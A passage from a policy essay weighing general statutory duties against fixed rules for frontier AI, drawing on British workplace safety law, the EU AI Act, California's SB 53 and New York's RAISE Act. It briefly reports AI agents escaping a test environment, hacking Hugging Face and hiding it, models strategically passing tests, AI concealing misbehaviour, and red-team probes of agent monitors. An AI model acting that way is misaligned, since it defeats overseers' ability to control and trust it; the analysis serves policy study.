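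The same researchers later studied a federal programme that had used a lottery to decide which dangerous workplaces to inspect. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, covers 13,251 workplaces. Being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years. Only about 80% of the chosen workplaces were inspected, and the estimated reduction at those was 4%, or 0.8 injuries each. At about $3,400 an inspection, the agency spent roughly $4,250 for each injury avoided. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

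This estimate is probably too low because, over the next three years, inspectors also visited 24% of the workplaces that had lost the lottery, which made the two groups more alike. Dividing the 3% effect by the difference in inspection rates, 56 percentage points, gives a rough estimate of 5%. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated that each inspection under the programme prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. They calculated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose workplaces.

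Better targeting of inspections matters because they are rare. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) notes that the federal agency and its state partners can visit less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces they cover. The experiments do not measure how many firms take precautions because an inspector might come, so they leave out one benefit of inspection.

These results weaken the argument that a clear legal duty can work without inspectors. American employers already had detailed standards to follow, yet they had fewer injuries after an inspector visited. A general duty leaves more open to interpretation, so a visit might achieve more under British law, but the inspector would also need more skill. The trials measured common injuries, and nobody could run a similar trial on disasters as rare as Pike River.

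### What Decker found missing

In a review completed in 2015 and published in 2018, Decker looked for evidence on the choice between goals and rules in fields as varied as accounting, food safety and nursing homes. Theory gave him a reasonably clear guide. Detailed rules take a regulator a lot of work to write but little to apply, so they suit situations that recur often in much the same form. Goals suit rare or varied activities, because nobody has to work out in advance what the law should require in cases that may never arise.

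The evidence was much more limited, and most of it was about places that had replaced rules with goals, because those experiments attracted the most attention. Decker relied on published material and conversations with regulators for his British case studies. HSE told him that firms had become more innovative in how they complied, but this is weak evidence because HSE was judging its own system.

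One of his examples comes close to isolating the effect of the law's form. In 1995 Montana replaced its numerical daytime speed limit with a requirement to drive in a "reasonable and prudent" way, and restored a numerical limit about three years later. A study of the change found little effect on how local people drove, but more fast and reckless driving by visitors. Drivers and police disagreed about what the law required, and disputed cases built up in the courts. Local drivers seem to have followed shared habits that visitors lacked. A general duty may likewise work better in an established industry than in one whose firms have not yet agreed on what is prudent.

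Evidence from nursing homes favours broad standards. Australia adopted 31 of them for its homes in the late 1980s, while most American states had more than a thousand rules. In Illinois, inspectors counted the pictures on the walls, so staff taped up magazine pages before each visit. Elsewhere, staff wheeled sleeping residents into activity rooms to record them as taking part. The researcher John Braithwaite judged the Australian system more effective, partly because no list of rules can define a homelike place.

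Decker's main complaint was that a fair assessment needs an estimate of what would have happened under the other kind of law. The leaking homes in New Zealand show how difficult it is to make one. While builders were using their new freedom, buyers were demanding more apartments and Mediterranean-style houses with plaster finishes. Two government reports identified the faults of the new system but opposed a return to highly prescriptive codes. The political scientist Peter May thought that the old codes would not have prevented the leaks, but that inspectors would probably have caught the problem before it became a crisis.

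## General duties and fixed limits in current AI law

British employers who use AI at work already have a general duty to control its risks. In a statement dated 31 December 2025, HSE explains that the 1974 Act is goal-setting law, so it applies whatever technology an employer uses. If a warehouse uses AI to steer forklift trucks, the employer must assess the risk that a truck will hit someone and reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE expects employers to consider cyber security too, since an attacker might take control of the trucks. HSE also regulates the use of AI in the design, manufacture and supply of workplace machinery.

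HSE repeats the argument from knowledge and calls it the central principle of safety law. But it is still helping to develop benchmarks for using AI safely, and hopes that firms will eventually manage AI as an ordinary risk rather than a novel one. Until then the warehouse, like the factory with the new resin, may have to work out some precautions for itself.

### Harm outside the workplace

HSE's remit covers workplaces and products for use in them, but not someone at home who uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers. Section 3 of the 1974 Act requires employers, including AI developers, to protect outsiders from risks their business creates, but HSE does not claim that this makes a developer responsible for what strangers do with its model. The section also covers only health and safety, not fraud or discrimination.

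*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that companies based in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction, develop most of the advanced models.

### What happened to the online duty of care

From 2018 Lorna Woods, a law professor, and William Perrin, a former civil servant, argued in work for the charitable foundation Carnegie UK that social media companies should owe their users a statutory duty of care. They modelled the duty on the 1974 Act because its broad duties had lasted for decades while workplaces changed. Under their proposal, companies would look for the harms their own services caused and reduce them, and a regulator would check the results. The government adopted the idea in a white paper in April 2019, and the Online Safety Act became law in October 2023.

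The Act is much less general than Carnegie's proposal because Parliament divided the single duty into many, which vary by type of service and content. It did so partly because people disagree more about which speech is harmful than about what counts as a physical injury. The government had planned duties on some material that was legal but harmful to adults, and dropped them in 2022 after critics called them a threat to free speech. A general duty on AI developers would face the same disagreement over political persuasion, though probably not over help with biological weapons.

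Companies can also comply with the Online Safety Act more mechanically than with the 1974 Act. A company that adopts the relevant measures in the codes of practice written by Ofcom, the communications regulator, counts as complying with the corresponding duty. This gives small firms certainty, but it also means that a company has little legal reason to act if its own risk assessment reveals a danger missing from the codes, which defeats much of the purpose of a general duty.

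The Act also soon had a gap in its coverage. It applies mainly to search engines and to services on which users can encounter each other's content, so a chatbot that talks to one person at a time and does not search the web can fall outside it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the bill was still before Parliament. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 has since given ministers powers to regulate AI, particularly to deal with illegal AI-generated content. Ministers had not used those powers by October, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026).

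A general duty covers new hazards only if they arise from the activity the law attaches it to. The 1974 Act places its main duties on employers, a category that has outlasted many changes in technology. The Online Safety Act attaches its duties to types of service, and a new type appeared before the bill became law. Ofcom also had to wait until March 2025, almost six years after the white paper, to enforce even the first of these duties, which covers illegal content.

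### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to a general duty on developers of frontier models. Article 55 applies to companies that supply general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. It requires them to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cyber security. It lets the companies choose their safeguards.

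A code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter must consider four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. They set in advance the level of risk they will accept, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. Much like British approved codes of practice, the code is voluntary, but a company that does not follow it must show that it complies with the law in another way.

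The code also contains fixed rules. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the scope of this duty is legally uncertain and depends heavily on the definition of "serious incident". A company could argue that an event falls outside the definition and that the deadlines therefore do not apply.

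Companies can release a model without the AI Office's approval. The European Commission can evaluate a model and, if it finds a serious systemic risk, require the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. This power resembles a British prohibition notice more than an accepted safety case, because the regulator has to find the problem and act on it.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers.

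Under California's SB 53, the state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking a framework the company wrote itself, but the law sets no standard for how safe a model must be. The operator of a North Sea oil platform is also bound by its own safety case, but only after HSE has judged the case good enough. SB 53 requires no such judgment, so a company may benefit from promising little.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have imposed a broader duty on developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it applied to models based on their cost and size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

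New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, had a similar history. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law instead follows California's closely, although it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

| Law | Goals | Fixed rules | Permission needed before release |
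|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Assess and mitigate systemic risks; adequate cyber security | Notify the Commission of a qualifying model within two weeks; deadlines for reporting incidents | No |
| California's SB 53 | Only those the developer sets in its own framework | Publish the framework and model reports; report incidents within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | Similar to California's, but report incidents within 72 hours | No |

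Congress may yet override the state laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The draft would also bar states from making or enforcing laws on the development of AI models for three years.

### Models below the threshold

All three laws use training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, to decide which models they cover. The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Legislators chose compute because it was easy to count and correlated with capability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that when the EU drafted its law, pre-training, in which a model learns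 from a huge body of text, took 90% to 99% of the compute. More pre-training compute reliably produced a more capable model. Developers now rely much more on other methods, such as training a model on another model's output.

In December 2026 Anthropic showed that the measure had become less reliable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, added that outside estimates had usually been too high. Kaplan's figure includes training after pre-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

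Anthropic did not give a figure for each model. In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov guessed that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, were above 10^26 and that several earlier Opus models were below it. The table uses those guesses.

| Training compute | Claude models probably in this range | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10^26 | Mythos, Fable, Opus 5.5 | Presumed to have systemic risk | Frontier model |
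| 10^25 to 10^26 | Several earlier Opus models | Presumed to have systemic risk | Not a frontier model |
| Under 10^25 | None identified | Covered if the Commission designates it | Not a frontier model |

A model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, for example, would be at three times the European threshold but less than a third of the American one. Anthropic said that many of its models had used considerably less than 10^26 operations, so some could be close to the European threshold or below it.

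The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risks, based on criteria such as its benchmark performance, its number of users and the size and quality of its training data. A company can also argue that a model above the threshold does not present such risks. The threshold is therefore only a presumption, and the Commission can change it without a new Act.

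California has no such alternative test for a model. A company with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained a model over the threshold is a "large frontier developer", and must publish a framework and follow it. If Nesov's guess about Fable is right, this includes Anthropic. But the duties to report on a new model and to disclose incidents apply only to frontier models, so Anthropic could lawfully release a Claude model below the threshold without a report, even if it was among the most capable in the world. From 2027 a state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but they take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

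This illustrates the argument from lag. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train today could be matched next year with 10^26, which is no longer above the American threshold, and the year after with about 3 × 10^25. The law would not cover these later models, though they would be just as dangerous as the first.

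A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028, as computing power became cheaper and more companies could afford large training runs. They found that a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would cover a steadier number of models each year. A relative threshold would keep the law focused on the biggest models but miss a small model that was unusually capable.

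Kaplan was responding to a different proposal, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. A developer would not cross each limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Such a limit would be based on the model instead of what went into it, much as the limits on shale gas drilling were based on tremors instead of fluid. But as Kaplan points out, loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. A limit based on loss could therefore miss much of what makes a model dangerous.

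A general duty on developers would avoid the need for an exact threshold, but legislators would still have to define "developer". If they defined it very broadly, a student adapting a small model might have the same duty as Anthropic. The words "reasonably practicable" would reduce the burden on the student, who creates less risk, but would not make it clearer what the law required.

### A British duty to prevent harm

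Britain has no law of this kind for frontier AI. According to Rough, Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to bring in binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but had not introduced it by October 2026. In the summer of 2026, agents running on an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done.

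In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed a statutory duty requiring AI developers to prevent harm. The committee did not think the duty would be enough on its own, so it also wanted targeted rules for known risks, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. Parliament would have to decide which harms the duty covers, as it did for online safety, and how far cost can excuse a developer.

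The committee also listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, eight of which have a rough counterpart in the safety law that developed around the 1974 Act.

| Gap in AI law | Nearest counterpart in British safety law |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or risk | The gross disproportion test, together with recognised good practice |
| No legal power to demand access to models | Inspectors' powers to enter and examine workplaces |
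| No independent check on safety claims | Independent examiners of oil and gas wells |
| Weak controls on training and internal use | Containment rules for genetically modified organisms |
| No safety evidence before release | Offshore safety cases |
| No compulsory reporting of incidents | Compulsory reporting of workplace accidents |
| No power to stop deployment | Prohibition notices |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Consent to release genetically modified organisms |

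The other two gaps concern compensation for victims and protection for whistleblowers. Only the first gap in the table concerns how much a duty requires. In workplace law, Parliament and ministers filled most of the others with inspectors' powers, specific regulations and permissions, so a duty on AI developers without such measures would leave those gaps open.

The AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical specialists, already tests advanced models, but it is not a regulator and relies on voluntary cooperation. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, or action when the institute and the company disagree about the model's safety.

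### Duties on developers and users

Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had reached similar conclusions about different harms, including discrimination, loss of privacy and sexualised deepfakes. The committee of MPs and peers called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. It complained that large developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses are often less powerful and less able to spot the risks. It wanted responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

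Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reports that the committee's 20 recommendations include due diligence duties on developers as well as users, and a ban on using AI to infer people's emotions. The duties apply the argument from knowledge to a supply chain, as the 1974 Act does by giving duties to both the factory and the designer of its machinery. With the ban, the committee sought to add a fixed prohibition to these flexible duties.

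Other parliamentarians prefer prohibitions or emergency powers. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by Alex Sobel, chair of the human rights committee. The government said this was not the right approach. Peers have also called for a power to shut down dangerous AI systems in an emergency, according to *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026).

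### International principles first

Ministers accept part of the case for outside checks. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government could not rely only on developers to assess and manage the risks of their own technology (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would consider how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services.

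The government then tabled a clause for that bill with much wider effect. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refused to cooperate. The bill could cover a developer because an energy company or data centre used its model. Smith objects that Parliament had little time to examine the clause and that Britain depends on foreign models. She cites research finding that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain, and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. An AI developer can respond to a strict safety law by more or less keeping its models out of Britain while still selling them elsewhere, which a factory owner cannot easily do with a factory.

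The government has not committed to a dedicated AI law. Its reply to the human rights committee on 20 November emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days later, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that international principles should come before further national legislation. He hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree on them at its November 2027 summit, but acknowledged that governments might need to start on safeguards sooner.

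Burnham proposed four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification and the use of AI for good (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Verification might involve independent experts working inside the companies. These goals are very general, and nobody yet has a legal duty to meet them. Turning them into law could take years, as it did with the Seveso Directive. The general duties covered chemical plants in the meantime, but no equivalent duty covers frontier models outside the workplace.

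## Whether the argument holds for frontier AI

In Britain, general duties worked best where employers understood the danger, inspectors could check their precautions, and somebody had already worked out which precautions were good enough. Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions. The arguments from lag, knowledge and coverage depend on the conditions in different ways, so one may hold for frontier AI while another fails.

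### Lag

The argument from lag is stronger for frontier AI than it was for guard-rails or chemical plants. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from misuse prevention. For several years, work on getting models to refuse dangerous requests relied heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. By 2024, research suggested that changing how a model represents harmful behaviour internally might be more effective. A rule requiring human feedback would have tied developers to the older method.

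A general duty avoids this problem by leaving the details to good practice, but good practice can be out of date too. HSE published guidance on carbon nanotubes less than ten months after the Edinburgh experiment, and it could borrow most of the precautions from work with other dangerous dusts. Regulators may have less time with AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, ten months would bring about as much progress on these tasks as twenty months did before.

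HSE recognises a standard as good practice only after discussion with employers, unions and others, whereas AI developers have devised many of their own safety methods. Schuett and colleagues treat this as a reason to leave developers free to innovate. It is also a reason for caution, because the cladding manufacturers at Grenfell heavily influenced the tests that made their products look safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, add that engineers in other industries can derive safety requirements from established regulations and standards, which frontier AI still lacks.

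Outsiders have begun to fill the gap. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute have written outline safety cases, and the European Union has a code of practice. These give a regulator something to start from, but far less than HSE had for dust or falls. The argument from lag is therefore a good reason not to fix technical methods in law, but it does not provide the guidance that a flexible duty needs instead.

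### Knowledge

AI developers know more about their models than anyone else. They employ many of the leading safety researchers and can give them unrestricted access to the models. But Nypro also knew its plant better than any outsider, and nobody there recognised the danger of the bypass pipe.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) points out that even developers do not understand how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. Testing can make up for some of this ignorance, but a model, unlike a corroded stairway, may change its behaviour strategically to pass a test.

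One objection is that a duty to reduce a risk means little to a company that cannot measure the risk. Supporters of the duty can answer that the company's ignorance is a reason to wait. The reviewer of a safety case starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince the reviewer otherwise. Buhl and colleagues conclude that developers should not release sufficiently advanced systems until they can do this. A general duty alone would be less demanding. Under the 1974 Act, the prosecution has to prove that a risk exists before the defendant has to justify its precautions. Uncertainty about the danger can therefore help the defendant, whereas it counts against a developer that needs permission.

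A company may also know more than it publishes. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company was to the threshold or how unsure it was.

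### What METR could see and publish

METR learned this because Anthropic gave it access. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

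METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details might help its competitors move faster. That is a serious concern, since publication could have intensified the race between developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. But they cannot check how METR interpreted that evidence, which matters because METR thought much of it had several plausible interpretations.

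Regulation can be effective despite this kind of secrecy. HSE can examine confidential documents without publishing them, and the public does not need to see every page of an offshore safety case if a competent regulator has read it. But HSE's inspectors have a legal right to enter workplaces and investigate, whereas METR depended on Anthropic's consent and had no power to make the company change anything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the full evidence.

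The reviews also show that outside experts can find weaknesses in a developer's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that were not detailed enough. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

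Some people doubt that a government could match the developers' expertise. Schuett and colleagues reply that judging whether a company's precautions are adequate is much easier than writing detailed rules, and that a regulator can ask independent specialists for help. METR's work supports them. It took two and a half people eleven weeks, little more than half a year's work for one person, and a regulator could afford to repeat that at each of the leading companies. Recruiting the right people would be harder. According to its *Updates*, METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, and a public regulator would have to compete with METR and the developers for the same specialists.

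So the argument from knowledge justifies placing the duty on AI developers, as it did for factory owners, but it does not justify trusting the developers' conclusions. To check those conclusions, an inspector would need legal powers that METR does not have.

### Coverage

A general duty on AI developers would apply to dangers nobody had listed and to models below any compute threshold, which is its clearest advantage over the current laws. According to the argument from coverage, the duty will also require more as knowledge grows, and in Britain much of that knowledge came from frequent accidents. Employers and inspectors could learn from thousands of falls a year, and offshore regulators could count gas leaks rather than learning only from disasters such as Piper Alpha.

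AI also produces many minor failures, such as agents ignoring instructions and users getting past a model's safeguards. In written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, discussed patterns in such incidents across the industry. Developers can learn a good deal from these failures about losing control of AI agents, but less about biological weapons, where the first clear sign of harm outside a laboratory might be an outbreak. METR has also warned that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, whereas in the oil industry only people can conceal a gas leak.

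British inspectors could also usually stop a dangerous activity. A prohibition notice could take a machine out of use, and a developer can similarly withdraw a model that people use through its website. But if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone may have copied them and nobody can recall the copies. Withdrawal also comes too late for a danger that arises inside the company. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public release, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 had escaped from a test environment.

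Supporters of the British approach can point out that explosions are irreversible too, and that the law addressed this by requiring permission in advance. This is a good answer, but it is an argument for requiring permission rather than relying on the general duty alone.

The last condition is that a court can enforce the duty against whoever holds it. Most British employers have premises, managers and money in Britain, while most frontier developers are based abroad. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) observe in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that Britain lacks the United States' direct influence over the AI industry and the European Union's market power. They still recommend a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development. One developer, Google DeepMind, has its roots in London, and Britain could also attach duties to supplying a model in the country, much as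 section 6 of the 1974 Act covers importers. Companies might still withhold their models. American law could reach more of the leading developers, so this weakness comes from Britain's position rather than from general duties themselves.

### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues accept most of the argument for flexibility but don't think a flexible duty is enough on its own. They propose that governments start with broad principles, such as reducing the risks from frontier AI to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent experts would watch closely how developers complied, and some officials might work permanently in the developers' offices. Governments would also urgently build their own expertise. The law would probably contain more rules as good practice developed, though a few requirements, such as what developers must report about their models, could be specific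 from the start.

The proposal rests on seven stated assumptions:

- Risks are changing and poorly understood.
- Many safety practices are new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' interests differ from the public's.
- Regulators lack expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write rules.
- Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

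The paper acknowledges that the conflict of interest could support either approach. A company that wants to spend little on safety may exploit the vagueness of a principle or comply with a rule in a way that defeats its purpose.

They would prefer more rules if adequate safety measures already existed, if others could develop such measures as well as the companies can, or if legal certainty were a main aim. American nuclear regulation went the opposite way, starting with concrete rules written by in-house experts and moving towards principles later.

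The main danger of starting with principles is that the rules and inspectors may never follow. New Zealand's government imposed a general duty 18 years before the Pike River disaster but had still not approved a mining code when the disaster happened. Schuett and colleagues partly answer this concern by making close oversight and new expertise part of their proposal rather than later improvements. But principles are easy to write, so a government could easily enact them and postpone the rest. The British record suggests that Parliament should create the regulator's powers and fund its staff at the same time as it imposes the duty.

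### When a safety case is better than a rule

Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases over precise rules where experts cannot say which measures will work, rules are hard to change, developers know much more than regulators, and the activity is very risky. It also helps if developers are few and can afford the cost. In 2024 they thought frontier AI broadly fitted this description, though they said only that the risk might be high and were unsure whether the number of developers would stay small.

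Safety cases have their own drawbacks. Rules are usually public and short enough for outsiders to scrutinise, but a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret. A weak case can also pass because the reviewer has to use judgement. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. They warn that using safety cases may be unwise if nobody develops sound methods and competent reviewers.

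They suggest combining the two approaches. A regulator could use safety cases for the most advanced models, learn which safeguards work, and then write precise rules requiring those safeguards for later models of similar ability. Feakins and colleagues object to a related proposal for turning safety arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case should change with the system and its surroundings. British practice suggests the disagreement is smaller than it looks. The rules on genetically modified organisms specify containment measures but let a laboratory omit one if the regulator agrees it is unnecessary. AI rules could similarly set a default that a developer may depart from with permission.

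Feakins and colleagues have a more basic criticism of how AI researchers use safety cases. Much of the research is about whether a finished model is safe to release, whereas engineers in other industries build the safety case from the start of design until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests such as the one for bird strikes are only part of the evidence. For an AI model, those decisions would include what data to train it on and whether to use a new design that might make its reasoning harder to monitor.

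This criticism fits the disasters described earlier. At Flixborough the critical mistake came in a modification to the plant, and a safety case written before it opened would not have mentioned that change. A developer that keeps changing its model or giving it new tools needs to keep updating its safety case.

### What has changed since 2024

Buhl and colleagues expected early AI safety cases to rest on inability, the claim that a model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. They thought this argument would fail as models improved. The attack on Hugging Face has made it harder to claim inability for hacking, although the attack does not show that models can cause a catastrophe. Developers who cannot claim inability must argue that their safeguards will hold or that the model is trustworthy, and the methods for showing either were much less developed in 2024.

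Safeguards are now getting more outside scrutiny. In March 2026 a METR employee reported that three weeks of attempts to defeat part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents had exposed several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported similar results from a three-week exercise at OpenAI, conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research. The companies can now fix these flaws, but a safety case that relied on the systems before the tests would have overstated their reliability.

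More of the danger also now arises inside the companies. Buhl and colleagues used public release as their main example, but METR now guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If a developer's own models help build the next ones, a regulator that checks only finished products may act too late.

Other changes favour the 2024 proposals. METR's weeks at Anthropic were similar to placing a regulator in the developer's office, though temporary, and produced findings missing from the company's public report. European and American laws now require developers to publish or report some of what they know. But the assumption that only a handful of rich companies will be at the frontier may not remain true. A vague duty that Google can afford to interpret could be a much heavier burden on a small company.

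### Limits set by government

"As low as reasonably practicable" does not by itself set a maximum risk. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10 million chance each year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people, which Buhl and colleagues use as an illustration of an unacceptable risk. A safeguard that removed the whole risk would save an average of 0.0001 lives a year. At £2 million a life, and with the factor of 10 that HSE suggested for high risks to the public, the developer would have to spend up to:

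0.0001 × £2 million × 10 = £2,000 a year

If the safeguard cost more, the developer could leave it out and release the model. Under a binding limit, it could not release the model until it had reduced the risk, whatever the cost. If the true probability were 1 in 1,000, the most the developer would have to spend would rise to £20 million a year. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities well enough to know which figure is more accurate.

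Feakins and colleagues raise the even harder case of human extinction, a harm that might count as infinite, so that even a tiny probability of AI causing it would dominate the assessment. They think the gross disproportion test eases this problem because a developer may proceed once further safeguards cost far too much for what they achieve. But no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm, so the test works only if someone first puts a finite value on the harm or decides what probability to tolerate.

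British nuclear regulators make part of that decision in advance. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite guidance that treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In such schemes, the test of reasonable practicability applies between the two figures. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set such limits for AI, because setting them means weighing harms and benefits for the whole of society. A limit set in advance also makes it harder for a company to persuade itself, when a release is due, that the risk is acceptable.

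The main objection is that estimates of risk from AI are too unreliable to be a basis for enforcement, and that a strict limit on risk would reward companies for producing low estimates. Koessler and colleagues agree. They recommend using a limit on risk to help set limits on capability, meaning what a model can do in tests, and relying mainly on the capability limits. Capability is easier to measure than risk, and it is a better guide to risk than training compute is.

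Companies already set their own capability limits. METR's view that Anthropic's models might have crossed an early warning threshold shows why an outside body should judge when a model has reached one, even if the company set it in good faith. A government limit would still need regular revision, and a badly chosen test could give false reassurance. Such a limit would be most useful for a few extreme dangers that experts can already name, with a general duty to cover the rest.

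### A release decision

Suppose a developer runs a final trial before releasing a model, in which volunteers without scientific training attempt a written exercise that stands in for planning a biological attack. Ten per cent succeed with ordinary search tools and 40 per cent with the model's help, an increase of 30 percentage points. The developer then trains the model to refuse such requests and adds filters, which cuts the increase to 8 points. Each legal approach would treat these invented figures differently.

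| | General duty alone | Fixed rule alone | Duty with permission and a stop limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must do | Add every safeguard that is reasonably practicable | Carry out the tests and measures in the rule | Submit a safety case, stay below the limit and add every reasonably practicable safeguard |
| Who learns of the finding | The developer and anyone it tells | The developer, and the regulator if the rule requires a report | The developer and the regulator |
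| Who can stop the release | The developer, or an inspector who hears of the danger in time | The developer, or a regulator able to enforce the rule | The regulator, by refusing permission |

Under a general duty alone, the developer could reason much as Feakins and colleagues describe. It cannot remove every dangerous fact from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse. Because refusal training is imperfect, it adds another safeguard, records the remaining risk and decides whether to accept it. The duty covers this danger even if no legislator had thought of it. But the person who accepts the risk works for the company that wants to sell the model. An inspector with powers like HSE's could ban the release, but might not hear of the trial until the model was on sale.

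A fixed rule would work well if it banned any model that raised success in this exercise by more than 10 points. The developer could not release the original version and would not have to debate what was reasonable. But it could release the version that raised success by 8 points, even if another cheap filter would have cut the increase to 3. If the trial had tested a danger that the rule did not mention, the developer could lawfully release the original version too.

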